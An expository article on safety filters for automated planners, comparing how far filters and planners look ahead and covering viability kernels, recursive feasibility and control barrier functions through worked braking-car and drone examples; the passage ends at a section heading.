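# How Far Ahead Safety Filters Look Compared with the Planners They Check

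## What are a safety filter, a planner and their horizons?

A safety filter checks each action an automated system proposes just before the system carries it out, then passes, alters or blocks it. The part that proposes the actions is called the planner. It may be a hand-written controller, a policy that a computer learned by trial and error, or an AI agent working on a task. Engineers have put filters on drones, cars, walking robots and electric motors, often so they can use a planner whose behaviour nobody can fully verify.

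In their survey of the field, *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) argue for keeping the filter and the planner separate. In principle, the filter's designers need to know nothing about the task, and the planner's designers can leave safety to the filter. This is convenient, but it means the filter usually contains no information about the planner's goal or how far ahead its plans run.

### The loop

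A car is driving on a straight road towards a stopped truck. The *state* contains enough information to predict what happens next, in this case the car's speed and the gap to the truck. A *dynamics model* gives the next state from the current state and the action. In this example, time runs in one-second steps, and the car can either hold its speed or brake. Braking reduces the car's speed by 5 metres per second, and the car then travels for one second at the new speed. The *failure set* contains the states that the filter is meant to prevent, which here are all states with a negative gap. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "hold speed until the gap is under 30 metres, then brake".

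In each cycle, sensors supply the state and the planner proposes an action, such as "hold speed". The filter checks that action using the dynamics model or something its designers computed from the model beforehand. The car executes the action unchanged if it passes; otherwise, the filter substitutes another. The cycle then repeats from the car's new state. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, give a very similar example, in which a driver-assistance system can overrule a student driver or a learning algorithm in the student's place.

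Hsu and colleagues divide the filter's job into monitoring and intervention. Both usually depend on a fallback, which is a policy meant only to keep the system safe, such as braking hard. Some filters intervene by handing control to the fallback, while others search for the safe action closest to the one the planner proposed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also describes "pre-shielding", in which the filter acts before the planner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. In all these arrangements, the filter's calculations depend on accurate inputs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists up-to-date state estimates among a filter's requirements, along with a fallback for cases where the calculation fails.

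Checking whether an action leads straight into the failure set is easy but not enough. Hsu and colleagues point out that a drone that has hit nothing is already unsafe if it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control and applies it to conversation. Its hypothetical example is an AI assistant whose filter rewords a piece of advice in advance to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

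In the car the problem looks like this, starting at 20 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres:

| Step | Hold speed once, then brake | Brake at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 20 m/s, gap 40 m | 20 m/s, gap 40 m |
| 1 | 20 m/s, gap 20 m | 15 m/s, gap 25 m |
| 2 | 15 m/s, gap 5 m | 10 m/s, gap 15 m |
| 3 | crash at 10 m/s | 5 m/s, gap 10 m |
| 4 | | stopped, gap 10 m |

The car breaks no rule by holding its speed for one more second, which leaves it 20 metres short of the truck. From there, no amount of braking can prevent the crash, which comes two steps later. The crash is a *delayed harm*, and the state that made it certain (a speed of 20 metres per second with 20 metres of road left) is an *inevitable-failure state*.

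### How far a filter simulates and how far its decision reaches

Suppose the car's filter only simulates. It passes an action if some sequence of H steps starting with that action stays out of the failure set, where H is the *filter horizon*. The filter passes "hold speed" with H = 1, and also with H = 2, because the car can still be 5 metres short of the truck after two steps. With H = 3, the filter blocks "hold speed" because every three-step sequence that starts with it ends in a crash.

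A different filter for the same car could simulate one step and then look up the stopping distance in a table. If the car would need 30 metres to stop after holding its speed for that step, but would have only 20, the filter blocks the action. H is 1, but the filter has prevented a crash three steps away. At 40 metres per second, the same lookup can catch a crash eight steps away. The *effective horizon* is how far in the future a failure can be and still affect the filter's decision, whether or not the filter simulates that far. It equals H for a filter that only simulates, but can be longer than H for one that also uses a table, so a small H alone is not evidence that a filter misses distant failures.

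*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) confusingly calls a standard filter "one-step" even though it simulates H steps ahead. The "one" is the value of M, the number of steps over which the filter tries to stay close to the planner's proposals.

The same number of steps can also cover very different lengths of time. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter on an electric motor drive with a new decision every 150 microseconds. Twenty steps last 3 milliseconds on the motor drive, compared with twenty seconds for the car.

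### How far ahead the planner weighs consequences

The *planner's horizon* is how far ahead a consequence can be and still affect the planner's choice. Neither of the filter's two numbers determines it.

For a planner that searches through possible futures, the horizon is the depth of the search. In the example above, a car planner that compares all sequences of two actions and picks the one that covers the most road will hold its speed, since the crash lies outside the search. Deeper searches take much more computation, because A possible actions give A^W sequences of length W. Three actions give 59,049 sequences at depth 10 and about 3.5 billion at depth 20. Not every task needs a deep search. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an "effective planning window" as the smallest depth at which this kind of search is sure to yield the best policy.

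Planners that come out of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on numerical rewards, often have no search depth at all. They have a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. The planner tries to maximise

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward after the next step, R₂ the one after that, and so on. Every step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. To turn γ into a number of steps, people use the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ), which is also the sum of all the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … . A discount factor of 0.5 gives 2 steps, 0.75 gives 4 and 0.99 gives 100. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, note that tree-search planners usually take their depth from this same formula, and they treat discount factor and planning horizon as interchangeable. (Reinforcement-learning papers often call 1/(1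 − γ) the agent's "effective horizon". It describes the planner and is no relation of the filter's effective horizon. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* gives the phrase yet another meaning, as a quantity that limits how much experience a learner needs.)

The rule gives no sharp cut-off. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, uses a more careful definition from Lattimore and Hutter, in which the horizon is the smallest number of steps beyond which at most a chosen small fraction ε of the total weight remains. With a constant discount factor γ, the fraction left after H steps is γ^H. At γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the weight lies beyond the hundredth step, and it takes 299 steps to bring that below 5 per cent.

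A large enough reward can affect an agent's choice even when it lies beyond the agent's horizon. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between 10 points at once and a later jackpot of 200, which it weights by γ⁴. At γ = 0.5, the rule of thumb gives a horizon of 2 steps, but the jackpot is still worth 12.5 points to the agent, so the agent chooses it.

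Their other example is closer to a safety problem. One branch gives 10 points immediately. The other gives nothing, then 50, then takes the 50 away again, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ². An agent with γ = 0.2 takes the 10 because it discounts the later 50 so heavily. With γ = 0.5 it goes after the 50 and suffers the loss one step later. With γ = 0.9 it takes the 10 again, because the loss now counts almost as much as the gain. Lengthening a planner's horizon can therefore make it choose a delayed harm, and lengthening it further can make it avoid that harm, but only if the harm lowers its reward. A crash that subtracts nothing from the rewards doesn't affect the choice at any discount factor.

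Designers set a planner's horizon to suit the task. In small grid worlds, Samiei and colleagues got the best results with horizons of 16 and 32 steps when the agent had to collect 40 scattered items, and with 128 steps when a large prize vanished after a time limit. They also built an agent that changes its own mix of horizons as the task changes. A filter with a fixed horizon H could therefore look further ahead than its planner on one task and much less far ahead on the next.

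### Short lookahead and crude lookahead

A filter's lookahead can be short, meaning it covers few steps, or crude, meaning it relies on an inaccurate model of the world, and either fault can occur without the other. On an icy road, a filter that simulates fifty steps but assumes dry asphalt has a long, crude lookahead, while one with perfect physics and a horizon of H = 2 has a short, accurate one.

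Designers have decent reasons to keep lookahead short. The filter has to finish before the next action is due, so on the motor drive it has 150 microseconds. Randomness is another reason. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that an event with a tiny probability at every step will eventually happen if time is unlimited. Requiring safety forever would therefore rule out nearly everything, so designers often measure the risk over a fixed number of steps, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

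A model can be crude because it divides the road into ten-metre cells, uses rough probabilities or leaves out variables. Some omissions are harmless. A drone's destination, for example, has no bearing on whether it hits a building. Leaving it out also makes the calculation smaller, which helps a lot because the most exact methods become impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, by Hsu and colleagues' estimate. But the car's state leaves out the grip of the road, which is dangerous. If ice cuts the effect of braking from 5 metres per second per step to 2, the car needs 90 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and the filter will still approve gaps of 30 metres.

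The crude filter permits too much here, but it can also block too much. If its designer assumes ice all year round, it will require 90 metres of road even on a dry day in July. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic and took the off-ramp instead. Worst-case assumptions about everyone nearby have also made robots overly cautious around people, which is known as the "freezing robot" problem.

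In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated drone had to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5 per cent chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. The filter calculated the lowest achievable probability of a collision within 20 steps and blocked any action for which that probability exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building, which reduced its reward. With a threshold of 3 or 5 per cent, it flew through the gap between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unfiltered drone, and it learned faster and scored higher than with no filter. The stricter thresholds, however, produced fewer collisions during training. The filter looked 20 steps ahead in every case, so the differences between the filtered drones came entirely from how much risk it tolerated.

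A filter with a short lookahead can also block too much if it requires proof of safety by the end of its simulation. For example, a filter that requires the car to be stationary within two steps will reject every action at 20 metres per second, whether the truck is 40 metres or four kilometres away.

### The main kinds of filter

Filters based on control barrier functions (*CBF filters*) use a function of the state that is nonnegative on a safe set, and limit how much its value may fall in one step. *Reachability-based filters* use a precomputed set of states from which the system can still avoid failure (the complete set of such states is the viability kernel), and intervene when an action would take the system out of that set. *Shields*, most common where states and actions are discrete, remove unsafe or overly risky actions from the planner's choices. *Predictive safety filters* simulate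 several steps ahead while the system runs, and pass an action only if a backup plan leads from it into a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the system safe from then on.

Hsu and colleagues distinguish filters that evaluate a function from filters that explicitly predict what comes next. The filters' names don't always match this distinction. "Model predictive shielding", which *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists among the established methods, checks by simulation whether the system could recover from the planner's action, and switches to a backup policy whenever it cannot certify this.

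For all of them, the main questions are how far ahead a filter's decisions must reach to stop the harms its planner can cause, and which harms get through when that reach is too short or the model is too rough. A filter doesn't always have to look as far ahead as its planner. The table of stopping distances, for example, needs one simulated step to stop a planner with a horizon of a hundred steps, as long as the road is dry.

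## How far ahead must a filter look to prevent a delayed harm?

Once the car in the earlier example had held its speed for a second, it could no longer avoid the truck. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines the term as a state from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle, whatever path it follows. The definition covers moving obstacles and sets no limit on how late the collision may come. The term "inevitable-failure state" extends the idea to failures of any kind.

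The other non-failure states, from which failure is still avoidable, make up the *viability kernel*. A filter that only simulates can't directly check whether a state is in the kernel, so its safety depends on whether H steps without a failure are enough to rule out a later one.

### Sets that shrink as the horizon grows

Let F_N be the set of states from which some sequence of N actions keeps the system out of the failure set at every step. F_0 contains every state that is not already a failure. A state with a failure-free path of five steps also has one of four steps, so F_5 lies inside F_4, F_4 inside F_3, and so on. The viability kernel lies inside every F_N. The other states in F_N are inevitable-failure states from which the system can delay failure for more than N steps.

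*Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* (Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, 2014) uses these sets to study *model predictive control* (MPC). In MPC, a controller plans a fixed number of steps, carries out the first action and then plans again.

The sets are easy to work out for the car, which covers 15, 10, 5 and then 0 metres per step when it brakes from 20 metres per second. To belong to F_N at that speed, it needs at least this much road:

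| N | Smallest gap in F_N at 20 m/s |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 m |
| 1 | 15 m |
| 2 | 25 m |
| 3 | 30 m |
| 4 or more | 30 m |

The sets stop shrinking at N = 3. At lower speeds they stop at N = 3 or earlier, so F_3 is the viability kernel for a car that never exceeds 20 metres per second.

A filter with horizon H looks for a failure-free sequence that starts with the planner's proposal. The proposal uses up one of the H steps, so the filter passes it whenever the next state belongs to F_(H−1). A filter with H = 3 stopped the car from holding its speed at a gap of 40 metres, but it allows this at 46 metres, because holding speed leaves 26 metres and F_2 requires only 25. The car now needs 30 metres to stop. One second after passing the action, the filter correctly rejects every action, including braking, but the car can no longer avoid the truck and hits it at 5 metres per second even if it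 brakes from then on. With H = 4, the filter tests for F_3 and blocks the action at 46 metres.

This car therefore needs a lookahead of 4, one more than the N at which the sets stop shrinking. Boccia and colleagues attribute the general rule to a doctoral thesis, Kerrigan (2000), *Robust constraint satisfaction*. If the sets stop shrinking at some N0, every horizon of at least N0 + 1 gives *recursive feasibility* on the kernel. This means that a controller that starts in the kernel and finds a failure-free plan now will find one at every later step.

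The proof starts with a state in the kernel and any failure-free sequence of H steps from it, where H is at least N0 + 1. After the first action, at least N0 failure-free steps remain, so the new state is in F_N0, which is the kernel. The same argument then applies to the next action.

The theorem concerns controllers that choose their own actions, but the proof also holds when a planner proposes the actions. Even if the planner proposes the riskiest action that passes the test, the system stays in the kernel. With a shorter horizon, F_(H−1) contains some states from which failure is inevitable, and the filter passes any action that leads to one of them.

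Designers can find N0 by working backwards. F_(N+1) consists of the non-failure states from which a single action can lead into F_N, so once two sets in a row are equal, all later ones are equal too. The course notes *Recursive feasibility* do this for a system that behaves much like a block sliding along a track. Its position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1, and the controller can change the velocity by at most 0.25 per step. The areas of the sets are 4, 3.19, 2.77, 2.61 and 2.59, and the sets stop changing after that, so N0 is 4 and a horizon of 5 is enough.

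The notes also run a controller with a horizon of only 3 on this system. The block starts at position −1 with velocity 1, and the controller finds a plan and carries out its first action. The block is then at about −0.1 with velocity 0.75, and no plan exists any more: under full braking it would reach 0.55, then 0.95, then 1.1, which is out of bounds. In fact the controller had no chance from the beginning, because the starting state has a failure-free path of three steps but not of four. A longer horizon would have revealed this without curing it. (A stronger brake does cure it. When the controller can change the velocity by 0.3, the same three-step planning works from the same start.)

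### A braking car in continuous time

A more realistic car brakes smoothly. In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007), the basic example is a robot on a straight line with speed v and maximum braking a. It needs v/a seconds and v²/2a metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, with maximum braking of 5 metres per second per second, that is 4 seconds and 40 metres. (The car above got by with 30 metres because it shed its speed in jumps at the start of each second.)

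Suppose a filter accepts a state if full braking would keep the car clear of a stationary obstacle for the next 2 seconds. The braking car covers 30 metres in that time, so the filter accepts any state in which the obstacle is further away than that. If the obstacle is 35 metres away, the car still hits it under full braking, after about 2.6 seconds and at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour).

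Other horizons work out as follows. The impact speeds are for an obstacle only just beyond the distance in the middle column.

| Lookahead | Filter accepts obstacles beyond | Impact speed under full braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 17.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 2 s | 30 m | 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 37.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 4 s | 40 m | no impact |

With a lookahead of T seconds, the filter wrongly accepts obstacles in a stretch of road (v − aT)²/2a metres long. The stretch shrinks quickly at first, from 22.5 metres at T = 1 to 10 at T = 2 and 2.5 at T = 3. So if the lookahead is slightly too short for this car, the filter makes few mistakes, and those lead to slow collisions. In other systems, a slightly short lookahead may cause more frequent or more severe harm.

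Doubling the speed to 40 metres per second doubles the required lookahead to 8 seconds and quadruples the stopping distance to 160 metres. The 4-second filter that was sufficient at 20 metres per second accepts the planner's proposal whenever the obstacle is more than 120 metres away, so the car can hit an obstacle at up to 20 metres per second. If the car makes ten decisions per second, the required lookahead is 41 steps at the lower speed and 81 at the higher one, counting one step for the planner's proposal. Choosing H therefore also sets the top speed at which the filter can prevent these collisions.

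### Systems where the sets settle early or late

The required lookahead has little to do with how unstable a system looks. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann give the example of a number that doubles at every step, must stay between −1 and 1, and can be pushed up or down by at most 1 per step. From any permitted value, a push of the right size keeps the number where it is. F_N is therefore the whole permitted range for every N, and a filter needs a horizon of just 1. Their paper *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* gives another example, in which two variables affect each other so that they spiral outward, and the controller can push only one of them. F_3 already equals the kernel, so a horizon of 4 is enough.

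They also warn that the horizon a controller needs can grow rapidly as its starting state approaches the edge of the kernel. Their example has two variables. The second doubles at every step and must stay between −1 and 1. The first grows by the value of the second at every step and must stay between −100 and 100. The controller can push both, but the sizes of its two pushes may add up to no more than 1. Starting with the first variable at 0.5, Boccia and colleagues computed the shortest horizon with which the controller brings both variables to zero:

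| Second variable at the start | Shortest horizon that works |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 7 |
| 0.9999 | 10 |
| 0.99999 | 13 |
| 0.999999 | 16 |

Near the edge, the filter must look three more steps ahead for each tenfold reduction in the distance to 1. This makes sense because, even with a full push against it, the second variable can at best double its distance from 1 in one step, and three doublings multiply that distance by eight, which is close to ten. The general formula for a sufficient horizon is far too cautious for this system. It grows roughly like (1/d) ln(1/d), where d is the distance from the edge, so a tenfold reduction in d raises it more than tenfold.

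The horizons in the table are for steering the system to a target, but a filter only has to avoid failure. That can be easier. When the doubling number is exactly 1, for example, the controller can hold it there forever but can never bring it back to zero. Avoiding failure can also be harder, because a filter has to handle whatever its planner proposes. Suppose the planner in the two-variable system steers the second variable to exactly 1, with the first at 0.5. From then on, the controller must use its whole push to keep the second variable at 1, and the first rises by 1 at every step. The first variable reaches 99.5 after 99 steps and breaks its limit on the hundredth. A filter needs a horizon of at least 101 to block the action that leads there, although a horizon of 16 is enough for a controller that chooses its own actions and starts a millionth away from that state.

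Boccia and colleagues prove one condition under which the sets must stop shrinking, for linear systems with convex, bounded constraints and a quadratic cost on distance from the target and on control effort. If the total cost of reaching the target has a finite upper bound across the whole kernel, including its edge, then a finite N0 exists. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The doubling number, for example, has an infinite cost at the edge of its range, yet its sets never shrink.

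### Is a modest horizon enough in practice?

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (NeurIPS 2021), Thomas, Luo and Ma assume that predicting relatively few steps ahead is enough to avoid safety violations in practice. They also use a braking car as their example, because its stopping time limits how far ahead anyone has to look. Their method trains the planner to avoid failure and has no separate filter, but the argument about horizons is the same.

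Thomas and colleagues state this premise as a formal assumption that there is a number H* such that every inevitable-failure state leads to failure within H* steps, whatever the system does. This means that F_H* is the kernel and that the sets have stopped shrinking by H* steps. The assumption excludes any state from which failure is certain but can take arbitrarily long. They also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that an engineer has specified which states count as failures.

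Under these assumptions, they replace everything that happens after a failure with a penalty of C per step forever. The best policy then always avoids failure if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step and γ is the discount factor. The penalty has to outweigh whatever the planner can collect before the failure arrives, and discounting shrinks the penalty more the later it comes. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 for H* = 10, 1.7 for H* = 100 and 23,000 for H* = 1,000. A delayed harm is still preventable in this scheme, but it takes an exponentially larger penalty.

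A learned model must also predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The guarantee then holds only in states where some action is good enough even under the worst of those predictions. In unfamiliar states, the set may have to be so wide that no action meets this condition.

Thomas and colleagues trained simulated robots to run without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with the head. They tried horizons of 5 and 10 steps, found 10 slightly better and used it throughout. They didn't know H* for any of these robots. They averaged over the model's predictions because planning for the worst one made the robots explore too little, so the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm they tested. The robots had a fraction of the violations of competing methods, but still had some. The premise is reasonable for falls and collisions with stationary objects,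 because little time passes between losing control and hitting something. That reason doesn't apply to harms that build up slowly.

*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer result on short horizons. A common way to make a short plan safe is to require it to end in a terminal safe set, but such a set can be hard to design, so Perez and colleagues look for a guarantee without one. Their controller plans N + M steps towards a target and multiplies the cost of the last M steps by a weight λ. Plans that are still far from the target when those last M steps begin get a very high cost, and the controller avoids them if it can.

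They assume that planning M steps ahead already works in some possibly very small neighbourhood of the target. They prove that, for any λ above a threshold, the controller always finds another plan and the system settles at the target from anywhere in a larger region. Raising λ enlarges this region until it includes every state from which the system can reach the neighbourhood in N steps. Their example uses the dynamics of the two-variable system above, but with a limit of 10 on the first variable, and sets N to 10 and M to 6. The region grew with each increase in λ, from about 1.3 to 10,000, while the lookahead stayed at 16 steps.

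The result doesn't cover states outside the region, and it assumes a perfect model. The guaranteed upper bound on running costs also rises with λ, to as much as 10,000 times the lowest possible cost in the example. More importantly for filters, the proof assumes that the controller carries out its own lowest-cost plan. A filter loses the guarantee if it lets a planner take any other action with a failure-free 16-step continuation, unless it also checks that the next state is still in the region. So the theorem doesn't show that 16 steps are enough on this system for a filter that relies only on simulation.

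### When no finite horizon is enough

In some systems the sets keep shrinking forever. *Recursive feasibility* gives an example with two variables, both of which must stay between −10 and 10. The area of the permitted states starts at 400, falls to 69.4 after 10 steps and 64.09 after 20, and approaches 64 without ever reaching it. The program stops after 46 steps because the changes have become too small to matter.

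The reason is a corner of the kernel where the first variable is 10 and the second is 4. The controller needs its full strength to hold the first variable at 10, so it cannot correct the second, and any deviation from 4 grows by half at every step, alternating between above and below 4. If the second variable starts at 4.01, it breaks its limit at step 16, and if it starts at 4.0001, it does so at step 28. For any horizon, some deviation is small enough to get past the filter. The area that a long horizon wrongly includes is tiny, about 0.15 per cent of the kernel after 20 steps, so a planner that moved at random would rarely end up there. A planner that benefits from pushing the first variable to its limit would end up near it much more often.

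Wafo Wembe and Saoud (2026), in *A Trajectory-Based Approach to Controlled Invariance and Recursively Feasible MPC*, note that for linear systems the sets always converge if the permitted states form a closed and bounded set. As the example shows, convergence can still take infinitely many steps. The computation required by the usual method also grows exponentially with the number of variables. They propose requiring each plan to end inside the region spanned by its own earlier states. For a linear system with convex limits, the controller can then keep the system in that region forever by blending the actions it has already planned. A finite plan can therefore guarantee safety for unlimited time, but only because of this condition on where it ends.

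Moving obstacles cause the same difficulty in robotics. If an obstacle approaches at speed u, and the robot can accelerate in reverse as hard as it brakes, Fraichard's formula for the distance it needs becomes (v + u)²/2a. For the car at 20 metres per second and a truck approaching at 10, that is 90 metres, and the car takes 6 seconds to stop and match the truck's speed in reverse. The horizon is longer but still finite. But if the car can reverse at no more than 5 metres per second, and the truck approaches at 6 and never brakes, on a road too narrow for passing or turning, the gap closes by 1 metre per second even at the car's top reverse speed. A truck 600 metres away arrives after about ten minutes, and one 6 kilometres away after about an hour and forty minutes. Both collisions are inevitable, and the delay depends only on how far away the truck started.

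Fraichard concludes that a robot among moving objects should, in general, reason over an infinite time horizon, although looking ahead as far as its stopping time is enough when everything else is stationary. He applied this criterion to robots that had worked among the public. An automated wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm's central station accepted any velocity if the resulting collision lay beyond a set time. Neither the wheelchair nor the museum guide robots he examined had had noticeable collisions. Fraichard conjectures that this was because the people around the robots avoided them. If he is right, a robot's clean record in a crowd is weak evidence that its horizon is long enough.

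A filter can look less far ahead if it guarantees less. In *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, Bouraine, Fraichard and colleagues (2014) guarantee only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens, since they accept that nobody can rule out collisions among obstacles whose movements are unknown. The truck on the narrow road would still hit the car, but the car would be stationary. The failure set then contains only collisions in which the robot is moving, and the required lookahead falls to the robot's longest braking time plus an allowance for planning. Their robot computes its next movement while carrying out the previous one, so they require the lookahead to exceed two planning cycles. They also assume that an obstacle could emerge from any area the robot can't see, at top speed and in any direction.

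When harm accumulates slowly, the horizon a filter needs can be very long or infinite, even with no obstacle in the way. Suppose a drone flies out over the sea with a 30-minute battery and can only land where it took off. If its speed is the same in both directions, it passes the point of no return after 15 minutes, but its battery lasts another 15. At ten decisions per second, a simulating filter needs a horizon of about 9,000 steps to turn it back in time. This horizon is finite because the battery drains at a known rate. In general, if irreversible damage grows by at least c per step and becomes a failure at level L, the failure comes within about L/c steps. If the damage can grow arbitrarily slowly, no finite horizon catches every failure.

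No choice of horizon solves the problem of a small risk that never goes away. Suppose every available action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. The viability kernel is then empty, so the designer chooses a filter that blocks any action if the risk over the next H steps exceeds 1 per cent. With H = 20, the risk is 0.2 per cent and the filter passes every action. After 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at ten decisions per second, the probability that the system has failed is 63 per cent. Raising H to 100 changes nothing, because the risk is still just under 1 per cent, but at H = 101 it is just over and the filter blocks every action.

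## How can a filter that checks only one step prevent distant harms?

The table of stopping distances let a filter with a horizon of 1 prevent a crash several steps away. The same idea works for other systems if, before the system runs, the designer can find a function of the next state that accounts for later harms and that the filter can check.

### The barrier condition

Let h be a function of the state that is nonnegative on some set outside the failure set and negative everywhere else. Write f(x, u) for the state that follows x under action u. In the form that *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses, h is a discrete-time *control barrier function* (CBF) if every state x in the set has at least one available action u with

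h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x)

where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The value of h serves as a safety margin, and γ is the largest fraction of it that one step may use up. (This γ has nothing to do with the planner's discount factor.)

A short induction proves that the system never leaves the set. Suppose h(x₀) ≥ 0 and the filter enforces the condition at every step. If h(x_k) ≥ 0, then h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x_k) ≥ 0, because 1 − γ is never negative. So the next state is also in the set, where by definition another action passes the filter, and the argument repeats. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) applies the condition k times to show that, for any k, the margin after k steps is at least (1 − γ)^k h(x₀).

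The filter itself is a small optimisation problem. Given the planner's proposal u_p, it finds the available action u that minimises

‖u − u_p‖² subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x)

If the proposal satisfies the condition, the filter returns it unchanged. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this approach in continuous time to guarantee safety without computing which states a system can reach. Some earlier methods required that h never decrease, which amounts to γ = 0. With the barrier for the car below, the car would have to brake fully at any distance from the truck. Ames and colleagues let h decrease quickly while it is large and more slowly as it approaches zero.

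### Two barriers for the same car

Suppose the filter for the smoothly braking car makes ten decisions per second, and its designer sets h to the distance to the truck, h = d. At a steady 20 metres per second, the car travels 2 metres per step. With γ = 0.1, the filter allows this as long as the gap is at least 20 metres. If the car holds its speed at a gap of exactly 20 metres, the next gap is 18 metres and the filter allows only 1.8 metres of travel, but the car covers 1.975 metres even under full braking. No action passes the filter, and the car hits the truck at more than 14 metres per second. This h isn't a control barrier function, because it is nonnegative in states from which failure is inevitable.

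Subtracting the stopping distance fixes this:

h = d − v²/(2a)

With maximum braking a of 5 metres per second per second, h at this speed is d − 40. If the car brakes at a rate b, h falls by (1 − b/a) times the distance that the car covers in the step. Full braking leaves h unchanged, so every state with h ≥ 0 has an action that passes, whatever the value of γ. Holding speed costs 2 metres of margin, which gives these limits:

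| γ | Smallest gap at which the car may hold 20 m/s |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 42 m |
| 0.5 | 44 m |
| 0.1 | 60 m |
| 0.01 | 240 m |

With γ = 1, the barrier filter has the same limit as the previous section's 41-step simulating filter, but it doesn't need a longer horizon at higher speeds.

A lower γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. At a gap of 50 metres with γ = 0.1, the margin is 10 metres and may fall by at most 1 metre in the next step. Holding speed would reduce it by 2 metres, so the filter applies the mildest braking that stays within the limit, about half strength. Because γ applies per step, a designer who doubles the number of decisions per second must roughly halve γ to get the same behaviour.

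### Relative degree

*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) defines the *relative degree* of a function as the number of times one must differentiate it with respect to time before the control input appears. The first derivative of distance is −v, which contains no braking term. The second derivative does, so distance has a relative degree of 2. The function d − v²/(2a) has a relative degree of 1 while the car is moving, because its first derivative contains the braking term. The paper uses the example of a car that follows another at constant speed. The input has a coefficient of zero in the barrier condition for distance, so the filter can check the condition, but braking cannot change the result at that instant.

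Checking distance alone is enough when the planner can set speed directly, because an object that can change speed instantly has no stopping distance. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) simulate an object whose controller heads for a target at 0 metres, behind a wall at 1 metre. The filter has to keep the object beyond the 3-metre mark. With their settings, the filter does not intervene until the object reaches 3.6 metres, then slows the object so that it approaches the 3-metre mark without crossing it. They note that setting speed directly is unrealistic for mechanical systems, where commands usually set a force or an acceleration.

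A *high-order CBF* brings speed in by a fixed recipe. For the car, start from ψ₀ = d and define

ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + k₁ψ₀ = k₁d − v

ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + k₂ψ₁

with positive constants k₁ and k₂. The braking rate appears in ψ₂, so the filter can enforce ψ₂ ≥ 0. If ψ₁ starts out nonnegative, it then stays nonnegative, and the same holds for ψ₀. Xiao and Belta prove this for any number of layers. The guarantee covers only states that satisfy both d ≥ 0 and v ≤ k₁d, in other words a safe distance that grows with speed. Drivers know it as a rule about following distance: *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses h = D − τv for cruise control, where D is the distance to the car in front and τ a fixed number of seconds.

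The recipe does not account for how hard the car can brake. At the edge of the set, where v = k₁d, staying inside requires braking at a rate of k₁v. With k₁ = 1, the set includes a car doing 20 metres per second at a distance of 20 metres, which would have to brake at 20 metres per second per second, four times what it can do. With k₁ = 0.25, the brakes are strong enough at every speed up to 20 metres per second, but at that top speed the filter requires a distance of 80 metres, although the car can stop in 40. Moon and colleagues leave out input limits for simplicity. Xiao and Belta propose scaling down the functions that play the role of k₁ and k₂, which makes the filter act sooner, as lowering k₁ does here.

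Designers can avoid the conflict by starting from a manoeuvre the system can carry out. In *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) define h(x) as the smallest safety margin over the entire future if the system begins a fixed evasive manoeuvre at x. If the margin is distance and the manoeuvre is full braking, h(x) is exactly d − v²/(2a). *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2021) also uses future margins under a fixed control law, for the same reason.

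For an aircraft in a dive, Squires and colleagues use a barrier equal to the aircraft's height above a minimum altitude, minus an upper bound on the height it would lose while levelling out. They tested reinforcement-learning planners with filters based on such barriers in simulations of aircraft and of cars merging into a lane, and recorded no safety violations. Even a filter that was not designed to keep its interventions close to the planner's proposals scored about as well as the best methods without a filter.

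### Computing the best possible barrier

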